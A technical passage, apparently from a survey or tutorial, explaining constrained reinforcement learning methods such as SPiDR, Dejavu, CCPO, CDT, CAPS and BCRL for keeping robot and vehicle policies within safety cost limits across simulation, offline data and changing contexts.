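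If a policy has safety costs of 5, 20 and 50 on three simulated floors, the average is 25, which satisfies a limit of 25. If the real floor resembles the most slippery one, the real cost is about 50. The limit applies to an average, as it did with highways and school streets, but here the robot will operate on only one of the floors.

A policy's real cost can exceed the limit even if it meets the limit in every simulated variant, because all the variants may underestimate the cost. In an example from As and colleagues, the agent chooses once between a risky action and a careful one, then stays forever either in a state with a reward and a cost of 1 per step or in a state with neither. Suppose that in every variant the risky action leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 and the careful one with probability 0.50, and that both probabilities are really 0.05 higher. With γ = 0.99 and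 a limit of 54.45, the risky action earns more reward and exactly meets the limit in simulation, so training selects it. Its real cost is 59.4, and only the careful action would have met the limit.

The same construction works for arbitrarily small errors, but the violation shrinks with the error. With an error of 0.001 instead of 0.05, the real cost would exceed the limit by only about 0.1.

Training on a wider range of variants doesn't necessarily help. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with throttle parameters between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to 0.1–0.9. The car still exceeded its cost limit in the test simulator, which included tyre forces. The training simulator lacked these forces, and varying the throttle parameter does not add them.

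### SPiDR: charging for disagreement

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", keeps the randomised simulators but adds a cost wherever they disagree. It starts from an upper bound much like the simulation lemma:

J_C(real) ≤ average J_C(simulated) + γL_C/(1−γ) · average D_W

D_W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the simulated next states would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. L_C is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. A simulator that misplaces the car by a millimetre therefore adds little to the bound, unless the car is somewhere that a millimetre's difference in position greatly changes expected future cost.

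Both terms on the right are averages over the same simulated steps, so the correction can go into the cost of each step:

c̃(s,a) = c(s,a) + γL_C/(1−γ) · D_W(s,a)

where D_W(s,a) is now the distance for the worst of the simulated variants. If the expected total of c̃ stays within d in simulation, the real cost stays within d too.

Nobody can compute L_C or D_W without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces the whole correction with w·v(s,a), where v measures how much the simulators disagree and w is a weight that the designer chooses. Training then works as follows:

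1. The policy chooses an action in one simulated variant.
2. The program gives the same state and action to n other variants and collects their predicted next states.
3. It computes the variance of each component of those predictions, such as position or speed, and adds the variances up to get v.
4. It adds w·v to the cost of the step and continues in the original variant.
5. Any constrained learning algorithm trains on the resulting episodes, with the original limit d.

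In three simulated tasks, eight variants were enough to keep cost within the limit, and using up to 32 added little to training time.

The safety proof applies only if w·v is at least as large as the true correction. As and colleagues prove a relation between variance and real error under several assumptions, including that the real environment is close to the average of the simulated ones. Even under these assumptions, part of the bound depends on the remaining mismatch and does not shrink with more simulators. Disagreement between simulators is a good warning sign when the designer has randomised the unknown quantity, but it cannot reveal an error that every simulator shares.

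The experiments are encouraging nonetheless. As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on two real robots, with five trials on the race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot whose cost counted steps with a joint near the end of its range. SPiDR met the limit on both. Plain domain randomisation met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real robots. It also earned less reward on the car, because the car often overshot its target. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed its commands in only 12% of trials. RAMU had trained in a single simulated environment at its default settings, so that comparison probably overstates SPiDR's advantage.

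In six simulated tasks with a deliberate mismatch between training and testing, SPiDR met every limit and plain domain randomisation met none. One of the six was the race car with the missing tyre forces. SPiDR probably succeeded there because penalising uncertain manoeuvres makes the car drive more slowly, which also helps with errors that do not show up in the simulators.

The claim that SPiDR is safe "zero-shot", meaning without any real data, depends on the choice of w. As and colleagues start with a w large enough to make the penalty comparable to the ordinary cost, then lower it on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first deployment can be safe without real data if the starting w is large enough, but the good balance of safety and performance comes partly from this tuning.

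The SPiDR paper also tests the simpler remedy of lowering the cost limit d, as the simulation lemma suggests. On the real race car, training limits of 7.5 and 0 reduced the cost but did not bring it within the real limit. With a limit of 0, training found no policy that met the constraint. Lowering d shrinks the Slater gap, which leaves little slack in the constraint for the multiplier method. It also imposes the same caution on every manoeuvre, however well the simulator predicts it, whereas SPiDR's penalty falls mainly on the uncertain ones.

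### Requiring the limit in every environment

A robust CMDP replaces the average with the worst case. For a set U of possible environments p, the problem is:

maximise min over p in U of J_R(π, p), subject to max over p in U of J_C(π, p) ≤ d

The policy with costs of 5, 20 and 50 on the three floors now fails, because its worst cost is 50. If the real environment is in U, a policy that meets this constraint also meets the limit d there without any correction. But a set large enough to contain the real environment usually contains many others that will never occur, and the policy has to be safe in those too.

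The usual Lagrangian method is less reliable here. As and colleagues, citing Kitamura and colleagues, point out that the environment with the worst reward may differ from the one with the worst cost. A heavy load might slow a delivery robot and cut its reward, while a light load lets it go faster and hit things more often. The quantity to maximise is no longer the total of r − λc in any single environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can't simply maximise it.

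The proof of zero duality gap also fails with several environments, because it requires a policy whose visit frequencies are the average of two other policies' frequencies. That policy usually differs between environments, so no single policy that depends only on the current state achieves the average in all of them.

Kitamura and colleagues proved that gradient training can get stuck as a result. Each update follows the sum of two gradients, one that raises the worst-case reward and one that lowers the worst-case cost. If these cancel, the policy stops changing even though a better one exists. They instead set a target reward b and train the policy to reduce the larger of the reward shortfall, b − J_R, and the excess cost, J_C − d. Each update then follows only one gradient, so the two can't cancel. If the policy reaches the target within the cost limit, the algorithm raises b, and otherwise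 it lowers b.

According to As and colleagues, robust optimisation guarantees both safety and optimality, but it usually requires engineers to change their training programs substantially. SPiDR changes only the recorded costs.

### Keeping the safety and changing the task

Sometimes a robot's task changes but the physics stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this case. A policy called the safe guide first trains in a laboratory or simulator where accidents are acceptable. It receives the safety cost and, instead of a task reward, a bonus for moving to states far from its current one, so it learns to explore widely within the limit. In the real task, the guide collects the first data, and a second policy, the student, learns the task while imitating the guide. The pressure to imitate weakens as the student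 becomes safe.

Yang and colleagues prove that any policy that is safe in the source environment is safe in the target. They assume that the policy's expected cost is the same in both and that the source limit is no higher than the target limit. The proof takes one line:

target cost = source cost ≤ source limit ≤ target limit

The result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. The first rules out the simulator errors discussed above, and the second requires someone to have already chosen the target limit.

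In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) try to remove the assumption that the safety-related dynamics stay the same after transfer. An earlier paper, *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia and colleagues, 2024), describes a guide that trains with disturbances to its actions before it is transferred to a target environment with unknown dynamics.

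Interfering with actions is an easy way to imitate changed physics. If a disturbance replaces the agent's action with probability 0.05, the next-state probabilities change by at most 0.05 in total variation, so a guide that stays safe under the worst such disturbance is safe in a family of altered environments. The family contains only changes that some available action could have produced, so a disturbed steering command can imitate a gust of wind but not brakes that have stopped working. Zubia and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that their policies stayed safe after moving to environments with different dynamics.

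In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reuse a library of old policies. They assume that every task has the same transition probabilities, and that rewards and safety scores are weighted sums of the same features, such as whether the robot has reached a certain object. For each old policy, the agent stores the expected discounted total of every feature. It calculates how that policy would do on a new task by multiplying these totals by the new task's weights and adding the results. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of reward plus λ times safety under any of the old policies.

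The old multipliers may be wrong for the new task, so Feng and colleagues estimate λ again without training a new policy. Starting from λ = 0, the algorithm picks the old policy with the best combined score, raises λ if that policy is not safe enough and lowers it otherwise, and repeats. In a simulated set of four rooms, this led to fewer failures than fixing λ at 0 or 1. Re-estimating λ less often led to more failures. The method requires that some mixture of old policies meets the safety threshold on the new task. Feng and colleagues keep the threshold the same for all tasks, so their experiments do not test a change of limit.

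### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

All these methods try to produce a policy that will be safe after the move. Dejavu (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) instead tests whether a particular policy is safe before deployment. It applies when a safe baseline policy is already running in the real environment and engineers have trained a candidate to replace it.

The test estimates the candidate's cost from the baseline's logs by importance weighting. Suppose that in some state the baseline brakes with probability 0.8 and coasts with probability 0.2, while the candidate would brake with probability 0.6 and coast with probability 0.4. The test multiplies the costs from that step on by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 if the baseline braked, or by 0.4/0.2 = 2 if it coasted. Over many episodes, the average weighted cost approaches the candidate's expected cost. The environment's probabilities cancel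 out of the ratios, so an inaccurate simulator can't bias the estimate.

The product of these ratios can become very large over hundreds of steps, so Tangri and Calliess penalise the candidate during training for deviating from the baseline and cap the cumulative weight at about 2.7.

The test decides whether the average is below the limit d by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit and bets before each episode that its weighted cost will be below d. If the true average is at or above d, the bets do not favour the gambler, and the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The test accepts the candidate once the money reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. This bound holds however many episodes are run, so engineers can check after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. Doing that with an ordinary fixed-size test would raise its error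 rate.

The probabilities of error still add up over many candidates. Tangri and Calliess set a total allowance for this probability over the life of the system, 0.075 in their experiments, and divide it into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which sum to 1. Each new baseline gets the next share, and the method splits that share among the tests against the baseline before collecting any data for them. By their formula, the first test has an allowance of about 0.019, so the gambler's money must reach 53. If the candidate fails, the next one has an allowance of 0.0094, so the money must reach 107, although the test can use the data already collected.

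If the first candidate passes, its allowance carries over and the next test has an allowance of 0.027. The allowance can be reused because an accepted candidate is either safe, in which case the test made no error, or unsafe, in which case the lifetime guarantee has already failed and can't fail again. Tangri and Calliess also allow a probability of 0.025 that the first policy was unsafe. In total, the probability that the system ever deploys a policy with an expected cost above d is at most 10%, however many candidates it tests.

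Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu in three simulated environments, with a deliberately optimistic training simulator and 20 runs for each. Dejavu kept violations within the promised rate and earned more reward than the other safe methods, which included SPiDR and an older testing method that barely improved on the starting policy. CPO, which learned directly in the production environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit. They counted SPiDR as using no production data, but this leaves out the trials they ran in production environments to choose its penalty weight.

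Dejavu needs a lot of data. On average, each run used 9.57 million of the 10 million production steps budgeted for a running task, 8.65 million of 10 million for a navigation task, and 0.80 million of 1 million for a small frozen-lake puzzle. At 20 steps per second, a single robot would need five and a half days of continuous operation to complete 9.57 million steps.

Approving a candidate whose cost is close to the limit takes especially many episodes. On the running task, where the discounted limit was 5, the paper's lower bound implies that a candidate with a cost of 4 needs about 2,100 episodes on average to pass the first test, but a single test may collect at most 1,024. The method is therefore more likely to approve candidates well below the limit, and a poor simulator makes those harder to find.

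The guarantee also requires that the cumulative weights never reach the cap, since capping removes some of the candidate's cost from the estimate. The weights did reach the cap in the experiments, so the proof does not strictly cover those runs. The average share of weight that remained after capping was 0.80 on the running task, 0.92 in navigation and 0.98 on the lake. If the loss on the running task were even across steps, the missing cost could be as high as 20, four times the limit. The true maximum is lower, because the loss grows during an episode and discounting shrinks late costs. The evidence that the runs were safe is the cost that Tangri and Calliess measured separately for each deployed policy.

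Dejavu also assumes that the candidate's training used no data from the current baseline, that episodes are independent, and that the production environment does not change. Logs from dry roads are weak evidence of how a candidate will drive on ice, so the system would need new data once the roads freeze, or a way to recognise the change and adapt while running.

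## Policies that take the cost limit as an input

A limit-conditioned policy, π(a|s,d), takes the cost limit d as an input along with the state, so a new limit doesn't require retraining. The goal of training is a policy that achieves the highest expected return possible with J_C ≤ d, for every d in some range. An operator could then run the same network with a limit of 15 on one trip and 5 on the next.

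A designer who already has two policies can meet limits between their expected costs with little extra work, by choosing one of the policies at random at the start of each episode. If one policy has an expected cost of 20 and the other 40, choosing with a fair coin gives an expected cost of exactly 30. However, every extra policy needs its own training run, mixing these two can't bring the expected cost below 20, and the mixture may earn less reward than the best policy for a limit of 30, because V(d) is concave.

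### Why adding d to the observations often fails

The simplest way to condition a policy on the cost limit d is to append d to the state and otherwise train as usual. But the agent normally collects data at only a few limits, say 20, 40 and 60, so nothing in training determines what the policy does at a limit of 30.

The policy may not even learn three different behaviours. The limit is a single number next to a long list of positions and speeds, so the network can easily give it little weight. For this reason, Carrara, Laroche and colleagues pass the limit through a separate set of network layers in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019). Sharing one multiplier λ across all limits makes the problem worse, because different limits need different values of λ.

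Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried this design in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that reuses old experience. They trained the policy at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested it at 13 limits. With a simulated four-legged robot, cost exceeded the limit by an average of 8.47 across all 13 limits and 7.76 across the ten unseen ones, so the average excess was larger at the three training limits than at the unseen ones.

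### How CCPO works

Yao and colleagues' method, constraint-conditioned policy optimisation (CCPO), first learns how reward and cost depend on the limit, then uses this to train the policy at limits for which it has no data.

The first part uses critics, which are networks that estimate the total reward or cost to expect after taking action a in state s. CCPO splits each critic in two:

Q_c(s,a|d) = ψ_c(s,a) · w_c(d)

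Here ψ_c is a list of M features of the state and action, and w_c is a list of M weights that depend only on the limit d. The reward critic Q_r has the same form. Suppose accelerating in some state has an expected cost of 12 under the policy for a limit of 20, and an expected cost of 20 under the policy for a limit of 40. If the weights change linearly with d, the estimate for a limit of 30 is 16, although the agent has never driven with that limit. All states share the same weights, so all the data help to fit them.

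The second part calculates a target policy for each limit, using the critics:

q(a|s,d) ∝ π_old(a|s,d) · exp((Q_r(s,a|d) − λQ_c(s,a|d)) / η)

The target policy makes an action more likely if its reward minus λ times its cost is high, and η controls how far the target may move from the old policy. For each cost limit d, the algorithm finds λ and η by solving a small two-variable convex problem, instead of repeatedly adjusting λ over many batches of episodes.

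For example, the old policy might be equally likely to take either of two actions in a state. The fast action has an expected reward of 10 and a cost of 6, and the slow one has a reward of 8 and a cost of 2. With η fixed at 2 and λ = 0, the target picks the fast action with probability 0.73, for an expected cost of 4.9. With λ = 1, that probability drops to 0.27 and the expected cost to 3.1. A limit of 3.1 therefore calls for λ = 1, which the program can compute without running another episode.

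Finally, CCPO uses supervised learning to fit the policy network to the targets for many limits at once, raising the probability of the actions that are likely under each target. A cap on the size of each update keeps training stable. CCPO is slower than ordinary Lagrangian training because it has to solve the convex problems.

### What the violation bound assumes

Yao and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − α,

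J_C(π(·|d)) − d ≤ z · B(p) / N^β(p) · σK√M

N is the number of training limits, z is the normal quantile (1.96 for 95% confidence) and K is the largest size of a feature. B and β depend only on p, the degree of the polynomial that describes how the weights change with d. The bound shrinks as N grows, and it shrinks faster when p is higher.

The proof assumes that the true critics split into features and weights as above, and that each weight is a polynomial in d plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most σ. The training limits must be evenly spaced, and d must lie in the interval they cover.

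Nobody knows σ for a neural network, so engineers cannot use the bound to check whether a policy meets a safety requirement. The bound also leaves out errors in fitting the final policy, and it applies to discounted cost, while the experiments measure undiscounted cost per episode. It is more useful as an argument that a few well-spaced limits can be enough if behaviour changes smoothly between them.

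### CCPO at unseen limits

Yao and colleagues used five simulated tasks in which robots run between two boundaries or circle inside a safe zone. They trained policies at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested them at limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. They measured how far the cost exceeded each limit and counted zero when it didn't, so staying below one limit could not offset a violation at another.

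They also tested a blend of separately trained policies. At every step, the blend combines the policies for the two training limits nearest the test limit, with weights that can be negative. At a test limit of 10, for example, the weights are 1.5 on the policy for 20 and −0.5 on the policy for 40. The blended policies in the table were trained using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, with a Lagrange multiplier.

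| Average violation | CCPO | SAC with d as an input | Blended TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 0.22 |

On Drone-Run, CCPO earned about the same reward as blending (459 versus 462) with a tiny fraction of the violation. Blending actions at every step also lacks the guarantee that the coin toss provides. For example, if one policy passes a pillar on the left and the other passes it on the right, the average of their actions may steer into it.

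Ant-Run is the exception, because blending nearly eliminated violations there and earned only 5% less reward than CCPO. A designer who puts safety first should therefore prefer blending on that task. Yao and colleagues also gave the blend six training limits instead of three, which reduced its average violation from 16.7 to 12.5, compared with 0.7 for CCPO. But that average covers only four tasks, and Ant-Run isn't one of them.

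The split critics seem to matter most. On Drone-Circle, removing them raised the violation from 0.32 to 8.67, while removing the calculated targets raised it to 2.36. A related method, SCARED, also adapts using the agent's recent history.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

CCPO keeps d constant during an episode. Another approach gives the policy a budget that changes as it acts. Boutilier and Lu introduced budgeted Markov decision processes in 2016 for small problems with known probabilities, and Carrara and colleagues extended them to continuous states and to learning from experience.

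A budgeted policy takes the state and a budget b, and outputs an action and a new budget b′ for the next step. For each pair of action and new budget, a critic estimates the expected reward and cost from then on. The program plots these estimates as points, with reward against cost, and keeps the upper edge of their convex hull. If b lies between the costs q₁ and q₂ of two neighbouring points on this edge, the policy picks the second point with probability (b − q₁)/(q₂ − q₁) and otherwise picks the first.

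When the delivery robot's limit is 25, the routes on either side of it are the middle route, with a cost of 20, and the short route, with a cost of 50. The robot therefore picks the short route with probability 5/30, or 1/6. This mixture is optimal, but the reward r − λc alone could not determine it.

Carrara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-lane road, where the car could use the oncoming lane to overtake slow traffic. The budget was the fraction of time it could spend in that lane. In a second task, a phone system filled in a form by asking the caller to speak, which risked recognition errors, or to use the keypad, which risked a hang-up. One budgeted policy did almost as well as ten policies trained with different fixed penalties.

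The phone system kept within all its budgets, but the car, given a budget of zero, still spent about a tenth of its time on the wrong side of the road. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to a critic that underestimated cost. They also prove that the standard argument for convergence fails for their update rule, although the rule did converge in their experiments.

The training data also affected performance. In a maze with a risky, rewarding corridor and a safe one, ordinary exploration collected data almost entirely from the risky corridor, and the resulting policy did badly at low budgets. Drawing each episode's starting budget at random produced data from both corridors, and the resulting policy did well at every budget.

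### From the average to every episode

A budgeted policy still controls only the expected cost. It chooses the next budget, b′, instead of subtracting the cost already incurred from the current budget. So if the random draw selects the short route, which has a one-in-six chance, the robot has a budget of 50 for the rest of that episode.

Limiting the cost of each individual episode requires subtracting costs from a budget as they occur. Without discounting, the budget left after each step is the previous budget minus the cost just incurred. If it never falls below zero, no episode exceeds the limit. Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) adds a budget to the state to make the agent safe "almost surely", meaning with probability one. The policy needs this input because a robot with 20 units of budget left can take risks that it can't take in the same place with 5 left.

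The stricter requirement can reduce reward. If the delivery robot's routes always cost 0, 20 and 50, an average limit of 25 allows a reward of 17.5. Applying that limit to every episode rules out the short route and lowers the reward to 17. With a limit of 10, the same change leaves only the long route and lowers the reward from 13.5 to 10.

Certainty also takes more evidence. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, study agents that must discover which actions can cause damage. An action that causes damage with probability μ takes 1/μ tries on average to detect, so a one-in-a-thousand risk takes a thousand tries. Castellano and colleagues accept that some unsafe events during training are unavoidable without a model of the environment. They also consider a looser rule that allows a fixed number of unsafe events per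 episode, which amounts to a whole-number budget.

### Learning from logs: the constrained decision transformer

Where trial and error is too dangerous, an agent can learn offline, from a fixed log of past episodes. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced the constrained decision transformer (CDT) for this setting in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. At each logged step, the CDT receives recent states and actions, plus the reward and cost accumulated over the rest of the episode, and learns to predict the action taken. When the trained model runs, an operator supplies target totals instead, which might be a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. After a step with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the targets become 78 and 9.

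The network learns to match the cost target, but a cost limit only requires it to stay below that value. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mismatch as the main reason why simply adding a cost target gives unstable results. The reward and cost targets can also conflict. If no logged episode earned a reward of 80 at a cost of 10, a network given those targets may pursue the reward regardless of cost.

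Liu and colleagues relabel episodes to handle requests for more reward than the cost limit allows. Suppose the best logged episode with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 65 at a cost of 8. They add a copy to the training data, labelled with a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, so the network learns to respond to that impossible request by imitating the best safe behaviour. In a random environment, the episode with the highest reward may have been lucky, so they filter out outliers and sample from several episodes near the best one.

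The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) paper reports cost as a multiple of the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation. Over five tasks, CDT averaged 0.72, and a plain transformer with a cost target averaged 4.42. One task with a cost of 11.83 raised the plain transformer's average, but it exceeded the limit on all five. CDT without relabelling averaged 1.54.

### Switching policies and sharing out bad luck

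Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) uses the limit only to choose between actions proposed by two policies, so the network doesn't take it as an input. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues train one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost, and the two share most of their layers. At each step, both propose an action. CAPS discards an action if the cost so far plus the lowest expected future cost after that action exceeds the limit, then takes the remaining action with the higher expected reward.

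If the limit is 20 and the cost so far is 12, CAPS rejects a fast action with an expected future cost of 10, because the total would be 22. It allows a cautious action with an expected future cost of 3. If both actions would exceed the limit, CAPS picks the one with the lower expected future cost. Changing the limit changes only the number that the total is compared with.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that if the cost estimates are perfect and the cost limit d is achievable, the expected cost is at most d + Tε. T is the number of steps, and ε is the largest difference in lowest achievable future cost between states that the same action could lead to. In a deterministic environment, ε is zero, so the expected cost is at most d. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the expected cost to exceed d by up to 100.

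A one-step example shows the cause. An agent with a remaining budget of 10 considers an action that has no immediate cost and is equally likely to lead to a good state or a bad one. The lowest achievable future cost is 2 in the good state and 14 in the bad state. The average is 8, which is within the budget, so the action passes the check. But the agent may then incur the full 10 in the good state, and it will incur at least 14 in the bad one. Its expected cost can therefore be 12, which is over the limit, although every decision looked acceptable.

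Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, correct this in a method called budget-conditioned reachability (BCRL). They update the budget δ by

δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s,a)) / γ

V(s′) is the lowest achievable cost from the next state, and Q(s,a) is the lowest achievable cost after taking action a. Each next state gets a budget of V(s′) plus the surplus, δ − Q(s,a). In the example, the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2, so the good state gets 4 and the bad one gets 16, and the average is 10 again. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a policy that takes only actions with Q(s,a) ≤ δ meets the limit in expectation. Individual episodes can still exceed the original limit, because an unlucky episode gets a budget above it.

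The method first learns V and Q from the log without using the reward. It then pairs each logged step with many random budgets, all large enough for the logged action, and runs an ordinary offline algorithm on the result. The log therefore doesn't need episodes recorded under different limits. The final network learns from this data to choose only permitted actions, but no separate check enforces this, so the proof applies only to the extent that the network has learned to do so.

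### Measured costs

Brahmanage and Kumar compared the three offline methods on 38 tasks, each with three limits. The table gives average cost as a multiple of the limit, with scaled reward in brackets.

| Tasks | CDT | CAPS | BCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks | 1.06 (0.54) | 0.76 (0.36) | 0.57 (0.38) |
| 8 Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks | 1.04 (0.68) | 0.86 (0.57) | 0.67 (0.58) |
| 9 MetaDrive tasks | 0.80 (0.42) | 0.54 (0.38) | 0.81 (0.69) |

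BCRL's average cost was below the limit on all 38 tasks. CDT earned more reward on the first two groups by slightly exceeding the limit. Averaging across limits makes the test easier to pass, since a policy could use half its budget at two limits and nearly twice its budget at the third and still count as safe. The averages also vary between papers. Chemingui and colleagues measured 1.66 for CDT on the same 21 tasks, so CDT's 1.06 is comparable only with the other figures in its row.

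Brahmanage and Kumar also trained policies on about two years of recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait, counting a cost when a ship came within 555 metres of another. In simulation, BCRL had such encounters in 26% of episodes and reached its destination in 88%. CAPS had encounters in 23% and reached its destination in 73%. The human captains had encounters in 30%. The other ships replayed their recorded routes and could not react, so these figures may not hold in real traffic.

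### Limits inside and outside the training range

A policy that works at cost limits between those used in training may fail at limits outside that range. The CCPO tests used 13 limits, of which three were training limits, six lay between them, and four (10, 15, 65 and 70) lay outside. The reported averages combine all 13, but the violation bound covers only the nine within the training range.

Limits above the training range are less dangerous than limits below it. When Liu and colleagues gave CDT a target cost higher than any in its data, its actual cost levelled off. A simpler imitation policy that also took the limit as an input did worse. Its cost rose sharply on one task, and its reward fell on the others. CDT's data was favourable because Liu and colleagues collected it by training another safe algorithm while gradually raising its limit. Ordinary operating logs would probably cover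 a narrower range.

A policy that takes the cost limit as an input can still fail to meet it, and does so more often when the limit is tight. Chemingui and colleagues tested the same policies at several limits. With a limit of 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 40 for the others, the main version of CAPS was safe on 33 of the 38 tasks and CDT on 25. With limits of 10 and 5, CAPS was safe on 18 and CDT on 11.

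Bai and colleagues' analysis helps explain this. Let α be the probability that the policy that generated the log produces the requested combination of reward and cost. For episodes of H steps, their bound on the gap between the requested and actual results grows in proportion to (1/α + 2)H². If α falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound becomes 8.5 times as large. Episodes with high reward and low cost are often the rarest in the log. Bai and colleagues add a cost penalty with a self-adjusting multiplier and give more weight to good episodes. These changes improved the balance of reward and cost on standard benchmarks.

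With several costs, a policy can face an unfamiliar combination of familiar limits. A robot trained with limits of (10, 10) and (40, 40) on collisions and energy has seen each number in (10, 40), but never the pair. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, found that CDT severely violated the limits in such unseen combinations. Their method trains a separate network for each limit to estimate how much reward is achievable, then uses a weighted average of the estimates as the reward target. It generalised better than earlier offline methods, but the average can exceed what the tighter limit allows. If one limit allows a reward of 80 and the other only 40, equal weights give a target of 60. Safety therefore depends on the method learning to give the tighter limit more weight.

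### Which limit to enter

A policy that meets every limit it receives can still exceed the limit beside a school if the limit applies to the average cost over contexts. CCPO's constraint averages over starting states. If CCPO trains on the highway and the school street together and learns perfectly, entering a limit of 5 beside the school produces a cost of 10 there, because the policy also uses the highway's share of the allowed cost.

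BCRL can avoid this, but only if the designer changes its default starting budgets, which are larger in states where safety is harder to achieve. If the lowest achievable cost is 2 on the highway and 4 on the school street, an overall limit of 10 becomes 9 on the highway and 11 on the school street. But Brahmanage and Kumar's proof holds for any starting budget that is at least the lowest achievable cost. A designer can therefore start the school trip with a budget of 5, and its expected cost will stay within 5 if the cost estimates are accurate.

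Someone still has to choose the cost limit. Yao and colleagues suggest different limits for an empty highway and a crowded city, but CCPO and all the other methods take the limits as given. Some applications make the choice easy. Chemingui and colleagues describe a crop-spraying drone whose cost is the power it uses, so its limit can be set from the battery level, but no sensor on a car can measure how much risk is acceptable near a school.

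## Where the rule that sets the limit for each context comes from

A context-dependent limit d(x) is a rule that takes a description of the context and returns a number. The methods described so far all need such a rule but don't supply it. A person can write it, or a system can learn it from people's behaviour, judgements or written instructions.

### Writing the rule by hand

The simplest rule is a table that lists a cost limit for each road type, patient group or task, such as 15 for highways and 5 for school streets. A regulator can object to a particular limit, and the table's author can defend it. After an accident, investigators can check whether the limit was too high or the car exceeded it.

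The table also needs an instruction for contexts it doesn't list. The program could apply the strictest limit, ask a person, or refuse the trip. A missing row is easy to detect. A worse problem is a context that matches a row whose author didn't anticipate it. For example, if a crew is repairing a highway on foot, the road type is still "highway" and the table still returns 15.

A formula can set limits for contexts that a table doesn't list. Suppose a designer accepts the same expected harm H on every trip and estimates h(x), the harm done by one unit of cost in context x. The limit is then d(x) = H/h(x). With H = 15, and h(x) = 1 on the highway and 3 on a school street, the limits are 15 and 5. A car park with h(x) = 2 gets a limit of 7.5. But the limit is wrong wherever the estimate of h(x) is wrong, and a designer might want less expected harm beside a school than on a highway, which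 a fixed H doesn't allow.

Some rules depend on too many things to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway. Cars can be close together in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but need much more room at high speed in bad weather. A table with three levels each of speed, traffic and weather already has 27 rows. Experienced drivers handle all these cases, so researchers try to infer the rule from how they drive.

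### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of experts doing a task. In the survey's grid example, the program first trains a policy with no constraint, which heads straight for the goal, while the expert takes a detour. The program then marks the squares the expert avoided as off limits and trains a new policy that avoids them. It repeats this until the policy reproduces the expert's path.

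*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes in its 2022 discussion of limitations that a policy may differ from the expert's even when the learned constraint is correct, because Lagrangian training is sensitive to the initial multiplier and the learning rate. Comparing the two policies might then lead the program to alter a constraint that was already correct.

Much of this work learns forbidden zones instead of numerical limits. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets the cost limit to zero and learns which states and actions have a cost. This suits a rule such as "never closer than 20 metres at this speed", but it can't express a tolerance, such as contact in 2.5% of steps.

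Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, produce human-readable constraints. Their program describes each moment of a demonstration by a few features, such as speed and distance to hazards. A decision tree finds boxes in the feature space that contain the expert's data, and everything outside them is forbidden. The program writes these boundaries as a list of rules and gives the agent a cost of 1 whenever it breaks one. PPO-Lagrangian then trains a policy with that cost.

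Many of these rules are accidental, because experts also avoid places that are merely useless. Baert and colleagues therefore count how often the learning agent breaks each rule while it pursues reward, and delete the rules it rarely breaks. In a small navigation example, this reduces six rules to one, which forbids the area where x is between 0.1 and 0.7 and y is above 0.3.

Rules learned on one task were also tested on another. In both tasks a simple robot had to avoid hazards while driving to a target (Goal) or pushing a box to one (Push). On Push, the rules learned from Goal led to a true cost of 54.5, compared with 26.2 for rules learned on Push itself. On Goal, the rules learned from Push cut the cost from 27.9 to 4.5, but reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5. The rules differed because the experts moved differently in the two tasks, and the method can't distinguish a difference in movement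 from a difference in danger. Rules learned from a car-like robot on Goal transferred better, with a reward of 12.2 and a cost of 41.0.

### Limits that leave no trace in behaviour

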